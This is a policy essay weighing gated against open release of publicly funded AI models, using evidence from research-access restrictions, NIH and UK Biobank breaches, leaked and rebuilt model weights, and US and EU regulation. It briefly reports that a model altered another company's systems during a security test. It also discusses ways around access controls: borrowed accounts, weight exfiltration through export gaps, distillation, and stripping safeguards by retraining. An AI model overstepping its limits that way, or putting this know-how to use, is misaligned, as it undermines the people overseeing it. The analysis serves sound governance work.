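The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for research. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch a gene on or off in particular tissues, and Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont required expensive licences, even for academics, and claimed rights over what they went on to discover. In 1998 and 1999 NIH negotiated agreements that ended these demands for academic research. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then had only to fill in a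 one-page form and pay a small fee, and no longer had to send DuPont yearly progress reports.

Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a rough record of use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared citations of the papers behind 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice with those of the papers behind 2,041 mice that the agreements did not affect. After the agreements, yearly citations of the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose by about 30% relative to the others.

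Newcomers accounted for most of the increase. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited that mouse rose by 38%. The 13% increase among those who had could have been due to chance. The citing papers also included 26% more keywords that nobody had previously associated with the mouse, which suggests people were using the mice to study new subjects.

The two agreements had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to obtain, and easier access more than doubled their citations in basic-research journals. Onco mice had already been available from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, but scientists needed a licence if their work moved towards practical uses. For these mice, the agreement raised citations in applied journals by 57% and had no clear effect on basic research. By analogy, withholding a model's weights would mainly hold back exploratory work, while a licence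 that forbids commercial use would mainly hold back applications. But the analogy rests on few cases, since only 28 of the mice were Cre-lox.

The overall 30% increase is also uncertain. When Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, allows for the possibility that the affected mice were already following a different trend, the immediate increase is about 15%, growing by roughly 5% a year.

In the final version of their article, Murray and colleagues found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although economists often worry that openness discourages invention. That worry should be even weaker for a publicly funded model, because the grant has already paid its developers.

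Under the agreements, scientists still had to work at a non-profit institution, sign a form and use the mice only for internal research. The study is therefore good evidence that light restrictions are better for science than heavy ones, but it can't show how much more research there would have been with no restrictions.

### Cheaper satellite images

In 1985 the US government handed Landsat, its programme for photographing the Earth from space, to a private operator. Each image cost $4,400, and buyers could not share it. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists pass images on for free. A typical study of change in three places needed at least six images, so its minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

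Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied the effect of the new Landsat terms using about 24,000 papers. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with many good images and others with few. If the old terms had held research back, the new ones should have helped most in the places with many images. The number of papers about those places did rise threefold relative to the others. Landsat papers also increased faster than other papers in the earth and environmental sciences, so general interest in the environment does not explain the change.

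Universities ranked between 50th and 200th contributed more of the growth than the top 50, and scientists outside rich countries contributed more than those in them. Many newcomers studied places near home that earlier users had ignored. One researcher in China, for example, used Landsat to study freshwater snails that spread disease in Sichuan. Outside the United States, newcomers worked an average of about 3,200 kilometres from the places they were the first to study. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that established Landsat users would have been about 5,800 kilometres away.

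Access checks based on affiliation and publications are most likely to turn away people like those who brought new questions to Landsat research.

The price and the ban on sharing changed at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also covers only one source of data. The comparison between newcomers and established users describes what happened but does not prove that cheaper images caused it. Images were also still expensive, at $2,500 each. *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications* reports that use of Landsat images grew exponentially after they became free in 2008, but it gives no comparison group for this later change.

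### Why gene patents seemed to do little harm

Williams had pointed out that the Celera study did not test the effect of gene patents, since Celera restricted its data by contract. Sampat and Williams later tested that effect in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They traced later research and commercial investment in the gene sequences named in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would have made patents look better for research than they were. Sampat and Williams used two methods to correct for this, and both suggested that, on average, gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

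This seems to contradict the other studies, especially the one on mice, where the restrictions also came from patents. The most likely explanation is that a patent alone does not prevent access to what it covers. A scientist can read a patented gene sequence in a public database and start work the same day, and the owner may never find out or object. Celera's terms, by contrast, applied before a scientist could see the data. DuPont used its patents to control who received the mice and what they did with them.

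The comparison mice in the mouse study support this explanation. Most were "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on that method but didn't enforce it, and academics could use the mice freely. So the patents that held research back were the ones whose owner made scientists ask for permission.

Neither Sampat and Williams's study nor the others tested this explanation directly, and an average can hide a few patents that did real damage. But if the explanation is right, how an AI model is restricted matters a great deal. BLOOM's licence, which restricts uses but not downloads, is more like an unenforced patent and has probably done little harm to science. A gated download is closer to Celera's terms, since people must agree to conditions before starting.

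### What researchers say about NIH's gates

Celera and DuPont restricted access to make money, whereas NIH does it to protect research volunteers. To measure how much gated access like dbGaP's hinders science, a funder would need to know how long applicants wait, how often the committee refuses them, and how many people never apply. Refusal rates alone would make strict controls look lenient, because they leave out postdoctoral researchers, who aren't allowed to apply to dbGaP, and professors who give up after reading the security requirements.

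Some responses to NIH's draft policy on human data describe these costs but do not measure them. FASEB, which represents 20 scientific societies with more than 100,000 researchers, welcomed common rules across NIH in its *Response to Request for Information on Draft NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (2026), but doubted that NIH's repositories had room for all the data the policy would send them. It expected the paperwork to be hardest on institutions with less money or experience. It also thought many independent repositories would probably fail to meet the new conditions, particularly those on sharing data with countries of concern, and that this would push still more data towards NIH. FASEB therefore asked NIH to pay for more storage and more staff to review requests, and suggested merging some repositories.

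FASEB also thought the draft was too broad. Its definition of personal health data would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people. The draft would also treat genomic data from at least 100 people as "large-scale", a threshold FASEB called arbitrary. Researchers studying rare diseases often can't find 100 participants. FASEB argued that the risk of identifying someone depends less on the size of a dataset than on how closely it matches public records. A funder that gates AI models above a certain number of weights could also misjudge risk by relying on size, because a small virology model may be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

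Individual scientists complained about the computer security requirement. In a comment that NIH published, Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists in poorer settings cannot readily meet the federal standard, which "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, supported protecting volunteers' privacy but called the standard disproportionate. She argued that it was designed for government information that could affect national security, and that most of NIH's controlled data no longer identifies anyone.

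Both scientists would benefit from lighter rules. But Tapert also said that thousands of approved investigators use data from her studies each year, so gated access can still support a lot of research. The two scientists' complaints suggest that the security standard may exclude more people than the identity check does. A university in a poor country can usually confirm that someone works there, but it may not be able to afford a certified computer system. If a funder wants strong security for a dangerous model, hosted access would put most of the cost on the host, and the funder could pay it once.

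### Which research needs the weights

Scientists can do some of their work with a model through a web page, but other work requires the model's weights. How much they can do without the weights depends largely on what the host offers.

| What the researcher wants to do | What this takes | Can hosted access provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and score the answers | Any form of access | Yes, if the host permits the questions |
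| Repeat an experiment years later | The same version of the model | Only while the host keeps that version running |
| Study how the model produces an answer | Access to its internal calculations | Only through a specialised research service |
| Test whether safeguards survive retraining | Freedom to alter the weights | Partly, with the methods the host allows |
| Analyse records that may not leave a hospital | A copy on the hospital's own computers | No |
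| Trace when an ability appeared in training | Checkpoints saved during training | Only if the host offers each checkpoint |
| Look for test questions in the training data | The training data | No, and the weights are a poor substitute |

Even research that only involves asking a model questions can go wrong if the model is hosted. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a chat page may hide other software, such as a content filter, between the user and the model. A scientist trying to measure how often the model gives dangerous advice may then be measuring the filter instead. This is fine for studying the service the public uses, but not for comparing how two models were trained.

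Hosts could largely solve the problem of reproducing results by labelling every version of a model, promising to keep each one for a fixed number of years and giving notice before withdrawing it. A publicly funded host could accept these terms as a condition of its grant, but keeping the promise would still depend on its budget.

Access to the weights has clearly mattered in research on safeguards. The groups that retrained Evo 2 on viruses needed the weights, and so did Hossain and colleagues, who tampered with 21 open-weight models. A host would have had good reason to block both kinds of work, because they look like attacks from the outside. If all these models had been available only through a web page, we would know much less about how easily people can remove safeguards. This is an argument for giving weights to some outsiders, though not necessarily to everyone. The groups that tested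 Evo 2 were specialists who would probably have passed the sort of checks NTI proposes. The tampering study would have been harder to arrange, because Hossain and colleagues would have needed permission from many developers, any of whom could have refused or taken months to reply.

For people who only want to query a large model, a hosted version can be more accessible than downloadable weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 cost at least $256,000 at early-2025 prices. DeepSeek's own hosted version charged $1.10 per million output tokens. A student with $1,000 could have bought about 900 million output tokens, ignoring the smaller charge for input, but less than a twentieth of one processor.

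After satellite images became free, many scientists still lacked the computers to process them. *Satellite Remote Sensing of Alpine Vegetation Dynamics* credits hosted platforms such as Google Earth Engine with making processing easier, including in places with little computing equipment. The images also remained free to download, so a scientist who dislikes Google's terms can still get them elsewhere. That would not be possible with a model that exists only on its developer's machines.

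### From genes, mice and images to models

The three studies that found restricted access harmed science apply best to models with no substitute. Between 2001 and 2003, scientists who wanted the sequence of a Celera gene had to accept the company's terms or wait. Landsat had no real competitors until the early 1990s. If the Swiss universities had restricted access to Apertus, most researchers could have used another open-weight model instead. The restriction would mainly have hurt people who needed its published training data or its particular languages.

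Unfortunately, restricting access to a model often harms research most when the model is riskiest to release, which is when a funder most wants to restrict it. For example, neither other scientists nor an attacker could find a substitute for a virology model built on unpublished measurements.

Delay may also do more harm with a model than with a gene sequence. A sequence from 2001 is still useful today, so a year's delay took away only a small part of its useful life. A language model may be out of date within two years of its training, in which case a ten-month staged release would take up about 40% of its useful life. The actual loss would be smaller, because trusted testers and approved groups could work with the model in the meantime. But the mouse and Landsat studies found that much of the benefit of easier access came from newcomers, who would get access last.

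In other ways, the studies may overstate how much a gate on a public model would hold back research. Celera, DuPont and Landsat's private operator charged high prices, and Celera and DuPont also wanted a share in what other people developed. A public funder could gate a model without charging anything or claiming any rights. The closest match is the one-page form that scientists signed for the mice after 1998, and research still increased greatly with that form in place. None of the studies tested anything like a committee that reads research plans, or a security standard that many universities cannot meet.

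Easier access may also help less when the resource is hard to use. Nagaraj and colleagues cite work suggesting that scientists may need experience and money as well as access to turn a new resource into publications. This is probably truer of large models than of satellite images, so a funder that opens a model's weights but doesn't pay for hardware would probably see smaller gains than Landsat's.

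All these studies measured benefits to research, using papers, citations and products. There was little reason to measure misuse, because cancer-prone mice and satellite images of forests are not much use to an attacker. Losing 20% to 30% of follow-on research might be justified when restricting a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it would not be justified for a weather model.

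A funder that supports many harmless models could directly measure how much a gate hinders research. It could choose half of the models at random, require users to fill in a short form to access them for six months, and release the rest at once. Comparing how many people used each group, where they worked and what they published would show the form's effect. The funder could then test a stricter gate in the same way before imposing one on the models it is worried about.

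## Whether access controls hold

Gated access works only if it keeps out people who should not have access and the people it admits keep their promises. Custodians of human health data have restricted access in this way for nearly twenty years. Some send approved scientists a copy of the data, and others require them to use a hosted platform. Both methods have failed in ways that a funder of AI models should expect.

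### What NIH knows about broken rules

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined NIH's controls on human genomic data. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) reports 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024, 36 of which involved restricted data.

Ten of the 40 cases were papers that did not cite the NIH database, which GAO did not count as a security problem. In seven cases scientists did research outside their approved request, and another seven involved a security breach, such as a compromised server. Unapproved people got access in three cases, and in three more the data still contained details that could identify volunteers. Three others involved later use that broke the limits, such as research for profit. The remaining seven were mixed, and in some NIH's own systems had let unapproved users in.

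Forty violations in six years is few compared with the roughly 47,200 requests NIH received across its restricted repositories in the 2023 fiscal year alone. But forty is a minimum, and nobody knows how far it is from the true number, because NIH learned of violations only from scientists' annual and final reports, people who reported themselves, and whistleblowers. It did not routinely check whether users encrypted the data or controlled who could reach their servers. The count therefore leaves out any breach that a university never noticed, or noticed and kept quiet about.

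NIH officials told GAO that they oversee too much research to review everyone's compliance. GAO replied that NIH could at least make better use of the reports it already collects, and recommended active monitoring. Harsher penalties alone might backfire, because NIH depends on scientists to report their own violations. It often imposed no penalty on those who did so and fixed the problem quickly.

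One NIH programme, All of Us, has stricter controls. It is collecting DNA and health records from more than a million people in the United States, and it requires scientists to analyse the data on its cloud platform. Officials told GAO that the programme carries out random audits and the platform raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data. GAO does not appear to have tested these controls. A British platform with weaker controls failed badly in 2026.

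### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers. Public bodies, including the Medical Research Council, fund it alongside medical charities. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, from *The BMJ*'s publisher, reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data.

When UK Biobank opened its data to scientists in 2012, it let them download a copy without names or other direct identifiers. Their institutions signed a contract promising to keep the data secure, not to share it, and to delete it when the project ended. According to an oversight committee's report for UK Biobank (2026), about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the rules changed, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it, though some may have done so without replying.

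Some of the data also ended up on public websites by accident. Journals often require scientists to publish their analysis code, and some scientists posted volunteers' records along with their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. UK Biobank tries to get these files taken down, but other people may already have copied them. The committee concluded that the only real solution was to stop scientists from having their own copies of the data.

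By then UK Biobank had begun to move in that direction. It had opened a hosted platform in 2021, mainly because whole genomes were too large to send out. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for all its data. Existing projects could still keep their earlier downloads until their contracts ended, and about 200 institutions got exemptions.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned the charity that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered summaries that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer the records of individual volunteers, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000. The charity monitored the internet for such leaks but had missed the listings.

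Staff compared identifiers in the sellers' material with their own records to work out which research projects the data came from. In two cases, the hospital responsible said someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, that person was a postgraduate researcher, and at Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee. The third case was still unexplained when the committee reported in June. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset behind it matched a different project in Shanghai. The committee warned that it had relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little of it.

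These people used the borrowed accounts to get onto the platform and a gap in its export controls to take the data out. The platform blocked downloads of the original data files but let scientists download their results, which they need in order to publish. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered tables of volunteers' records and exported them as results. The rules forbade this, but nobody checked the files.

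*Trust without safeguards*, an opinion piece from the same publisher, explains that other British data services have long had someone independent review results before release, because researchers are not experts in what a table might reveal. UK Biobank had been planning an automated check. It estimated that a manual one would need more than 80 full-time staff, because so many people use the platform.

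UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, and it knows of no case in which someone identified a volunteer without the volunteer's help. But Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported that the records could include month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and socioeconomic status. Someone who knew a volunteer well might be able to recognise that person from these details.

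### What UK Biobank changed

The charity closed the platform on 23 April, which stopped research around the world, and banned the institutions it had linked to the three listings. The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. Four of them concern access:

- prevent any further downloads of individual records from the platform;
- get scientists to delete older copies, and audit whether they have;
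- review how the charity approves users and how it punishes them;
- set up a security team to look for misuse.

The other five call for an outside review of the charity's computer security, research on how easily someone could identify volunteers, faster reports to the board, faster messages to volunteers, and a new decision on how much risk the board will accept. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought ending downloads was the most important change, because the old system had been "built on trust".

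UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May. Its chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), later announced in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would reopen in phases from September. At first, users would not be able to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Only institutions that had confirmed the deletion of data from finished projects would regain access. This gives universities that still need UK Biobank a strong reason to reply, but little reason to universities that no longer need it.

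The platform had not reopened by the end of September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* explains that outside experts and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied first. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, Collins wrote on 22 October that a security firm had cleared the platform but it still needed official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a 16 December event, mentions a "staged reopening". As of early December, more than seven months after it closed, the platform seems to be close to reopening or in the first stages of it.

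Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, note that accredited institutions obtained the data legitimately and then misused it. They want secure platforms to be accredited as well, to a common standard. In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the British government expects of organisations that give approved users access to genomic data.

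### What this means for a gated model

A gated download of a model's weights, like UK Biobank's old contract, relies on the recipient's promise not to pass on the file. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service* cites a long-standing criticism of this approach that also applies to weights. Once data leaves its original location, people can copy and reuse it without being monitored.

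The number of copies matters a great deal. Suppose that each institution with a copy has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, and that leaks are independent (the figure is invented). The chance of at least one leak that year among n institutions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3% for 30 institutions and about 78% for 1,500, the number that could download UK Biobank's data. If 30 institutions keep their copies for ten years, the chance rises to about 26%. So a gated download might protect a specialised model with a few dozen users, but a funder should expect the weights of a popular one to leak.

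Hosted access to a model is more like UK Biobank's platform. A model is easier to protect in one respect, because most users need only its answers, not the file itself. But the export problem returns if the host lets approved scientists work with the weights on a protected machine. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a limit on the size of exports should stop most attempts to remove it. A protein model with 650 million weights takes up only 1.3 gigabytes, and someone could compress it or export it in pieces. The specialised biological models that funders have most reason to worry about may therefore also be the easiest to smuggle out.

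Borrowed accounts are a bigger problem for a hosted model than for a data platform. The people who listed UK Biobank's data had to export it before offering it for sale. Someone who wants a model's help with a dangerous project may need only the answers, so a colleague's password could be enough. A host can make accounts harder to share, for example by tying each one to a physical security key, but a scientist can still hand over the key or type in a friend's question.

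The remaining control is monitoring. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, a letter in *Nature*, argues that hosted access cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users, and calls for real-time audits backed by legal penalties. Real-time monitoring would be more useful for a dangerous model than for health records, because the host might cut off a user before they learned enough to do harm.

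### Leaked weights

The best-known leak of a gated model happened in 2023. On 24 February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them over BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on their laptops. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak had left little for access controls to protect, though it was probably not the only reason for the change.

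Something similar happened to Mistral AI in January 2024, when an unknown user posted one of its unreleased models on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He also said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that could help trace its source.

A hosted model can also leak if someone breaks into the host. In October 2022 intruders stole the weights of an image generator from NovelAI, a company that sold access to it online, and the files soon spread.

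These cases show that a model's weights can leak within days, and that one careless or disloyal person with access is enough to cause a leak. We can't estimate from them how often access controls fail, because a gated model that never leaks doesn't make the news, and a scientist who quietly passes the weights to a friend may never be found out.

### Rebuilding a gated model

People can also get around a gate by building their own version of the model. Meta had described LLaMA's training data in a paper, and by April 2023 a group led by the company Together had used the description to assemble a close substitute. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model called OpenLLaMA on it, without needing the leaked files. By June they had published a version with 7 billion weights that did about as well as Meta's on many standard tests.

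In biology, an openly released model has also matched a restricted one. Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 but at first offered only a hosted version with limits on its use. DeepMind had trained the model mainly on a public database of protein structures, so other teams could train on much the same data. About six months later, in November, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which was about as accurate and free for anyone to use, including companies. AlphaFold 3 was not considered especially dangerous, but other teams could match a more dangerous model in the same way if it were trained on public data.

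Rebuilding a model takes data, a method and computing time. If a funder gates the weights but requires the developers to publish their data and training code, as an ordinary open-science condition might, the only remaining obstacle is computing time. That obstacle is serious for a very large language model but much smaller for a protein model. Publishing checkpoints weakens the gate even more, because the last checkpoint before the end of training is almost the finished model. A funder that gates the final weights should therefore gate the late checkpoints as well.

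A hosted model's answers can serve as training data too. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University paid less than $500 to collect 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's hosted models. They used these to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA, which then followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did. Later research found that such early copies had picked up the original's style better than its knowledge. Copying might work better on a specialised model that predicts, say, the effect of a mutation, because each answer is itself useful data. A host can limit how many questions each user may ask, but someone with several borrowed accounts could collect more answers.

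Access controls are therefore most likely to hold when the team also withholds data that outsiders can't easily replace. But other scientists would need those data to check the model, so a funder can't have both strong controls and full reproducibility. The funder could still let a few outside specialists repeat the work in private.

### When a leaky gate is good enough

Supporters of gated access can fairly reply that an imperfect barrier can still be useful. It may put off people who don't want to give their names, and delay the rest. If a model leaks, the provider may be able to trace the source.

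Access controls prevent more harm the longer they hold. In the earlier invented example, an open release would add three expected deaths a year for five years, or fifteen in all. If the weights leaked to the public after a week, as LLaMA's did, gated access would prevent about 0.06 expected deaths. If it held for six months, as AlphaFold 3's did, it would prevent 1.5. Hosting the model securely for all five years would prevent most of the fifteen, depending on how many dangerous people got in with approved or borrowed accounts. A private leak does less damage than a public one, since most potential attackers would not know about it.

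Six months is worth more in computer security, where defenders can fix weaknesses quickly, than in biology, although even there it postpones the danger.

A provider can trace a leak only if it can tell one copy from another. UK Biobank traced two listings to particular hospitals because identifiers in the data pointed to particular projects. A model provider could mark each group's copy with tiny changes to the weights, as Mistral's watermark suggests, though fine-tuning or compression might erase the marks. Even a perfect mark would identify only the group that received the copy, not whoever uses it after a leak.

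Access controls that sometimes fail may still deter scientists who are tempted to break the rules, since they would risk their careers and future access. They are less useful against carelessness, because penalties don't deter people who post data on GitHub by accident. The only reliable protection against such accidents is not to give people a copy. For a model trained on medical records, a funder might accept a small chance of a leak, as health repositories already do, and use hosted access to keep it small.

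The effect of access controls on an attacker who works alone and has few contacts is harder to judge. A gated download would probably stop such a person while the weights stayed within the approved groups, but not after a public leak. Hosted access offers better protection because the host can keep monitoring use and can withdraw the model.

Neither kind of gate is likely to stop a government determined to get the model. It could place someone in an approved laboratory, break into the host's systems, or pay its own scientists to rebuild the model from whatever the team has published. A funder worried about such governments should consider whether to pay for the dangerous ability at all, because restricting access after training may not be enough.

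## Who should decide, and by what rule

Most of the teams that built today's publicly funded models seem to have decided for themselves how to release them. That works while the models are weak or harmless. A funder that expects to pay for a dangerous model should settle beforehand who will decide, because the people and institutions that could make the decision know different things and are harmed by different mistakes.

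### Who could decide

The developers know the model best because they chose its training data and can test early versions before outsiders see them. But a quick open release brings them users, citations and sometimes promotion, and if someone misuses the model years later, nobody may connect the harm to them. They also rarely know what other teams are about to publish, so they may misjudge how much risk their release adds.

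A research team's university signs the grant agreement and will still exist when the team has moved on, so a funder can hold it responsible more easily than the team. Many universities already have committees that review hazardous biology, although the members may know little about AI. But a university gains prestige and income from its scientists' projects. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, a campaign newsletter, criticised a US policy that had an internal committee approve a researcher's own analysis of risks and benefits.

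The newsletter also complained that the department funding the research would make the national-security decisions. AI funders have a similar conflict of interest, because a funder that has promised the public an open model may see a blocked release as a failure. But a funder can compare all its projects, withhold money from a team that ignores its conditions, and hire outside testers. Legislatures and auditors can also question the funder, as the GAO did with NIH.

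An independent committee can include virologists, security specialists and AI researchers who gain nothing from the release. The US biosecurity board changed its advice on the H5N1 papers when it saw new evidence, though it had no power to enforce that advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, that would create a board within the executive branch to review federal funding for high-risk life science research. Such a board would need deadlines because its members lose nothing when a useful project is delayed.

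Security agencies may have information that nobody else can get about who is trying to build weapons and how good secret hacking tools already are. But they have a reason to restrict models too much, because people will blame them for an attack and not for a vaccine that nobody developed. They also often can't explain their decisions in public.

The funder seems best placed to make the final decision. It could let developers decide about harmless models, consult a committee about the few that might be dangerous, and ask the security agencies for evidence. How much freedom it has depends on the law.

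### European rules

The EU's Horizon Europe programme applies the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" to research data. Grant-holders must share their data unless they have a good reason not to, such as security, privacy or commercial interests. Teams that want to keep data closed must justify it in their data management plan, but they write that justification themselves.

The principle is about data, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as data. A call for proposals can settle this, as the call for open foundation models does. The principle also allows a team to withhold dangerous material more clearly than it requires the team to do so. However, applicants answer questions about possible misuse as part of the programme's security checks, which gives the European Commission a chance to add conditions before it pays.

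The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whoever paid for it. Developers normally have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If they release the weights publicly under a free and open-source licence, the first two duties mostly no longer apply. A gated download does not qualify, so a team that restricts its model for safety reasons has more paperwork than one that releases it openly.

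The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a national model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Most public language models should therefore qualify for the lighter rules.

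A small virology model would also fall far below the threshold, and it probably isn't a general-purpose model. The Act exempts models that developers make and use only for scientific research. So few of its rules apply to the specialised models that worry biosecurity researchers most.

### US policy on dangerous biology

In July 2026 the United States replaced its 2024 rules on risky life-science research. The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. If an experiment only might have such a result, an agency can fund it after an independent body has reviewed it.

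The policy divides the work among several of the candidates. Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five specialists at their institution helps assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them. The funder checks the researchers' statements, and the independent body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous results can lose access to federal life-science money for up to five years.

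An AI funder could copy most of this, but the policy mostly doesn't cover models. Purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agent, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in certain countries or if, outside the United States, it is done by institutions or people on a government list. The policy does apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous agent that a model designed.

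The White House science office will convene a group to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as an oversight body, but its only job under the policy is monitoring.

Agencies still have to explain how they will apply the policy. The policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says 120 days, which ended in mid-November. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December. Experiments that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until it does.

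The Congressional Research Service notes that universities had already drawn up plans for the 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, when an executive order changed federal policy. Funders that add release conditions should expect some weariness from universities at another change.

### The June order and the August framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up voluntary testing of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

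Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models were exempt. But an open model could face review later if its abilities improved sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

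Outsiders cannot check these accounts against the framework's text. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covers or who may read it. A university that wanted to follow the rules voluntarily would struggle to find out what they were.

If the reports are right, the framework would not cover the Department of Energy's planned open model, Genesis-Science-1. It would also leave out a virology model, even a closed one, because the order's tests cover only hacking.

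MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks it makes no sense to exempt open-weight models from the review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse the newer model from testing.

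Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, which is true but not very reassuring. A better answer is that reviewers should remove the safeguards before testing what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### The debate over restricting open weights

MacCarthy would also ban open models, but only those that fail a review. The usual objection is that people will download a banned model anyway. MacCarthy points out that most users get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that American law can reach companies that provide either service. Like takedown demands, a ban would probably work less well against a small biological model than against a very large one.

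Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that open weights discourage companies from investing in frontier models, and that a world dominated by open models would end with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Ball's investment argument is weak when applied to publicly funded models, since taxpayers have already paid for them and few of them can compete with the best commercial models. Advocates of public AI would also see state provision, the outcome Ball fears, as a success.

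An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, because most governments and universities can't afford to build their own. By the same reasoning, an American funder that closed its models might lose foreign users to Chinese ones without making those users any safer.

In September, Congress was considering bills with competing aims. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described one that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither appears to have become law. *Trade group urges lawmakers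 to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance made that request on 2 December.

### Export controls

Export controls can require a licence before someone sends a product or technical information abroad, or shares the information with a foreigner inside the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

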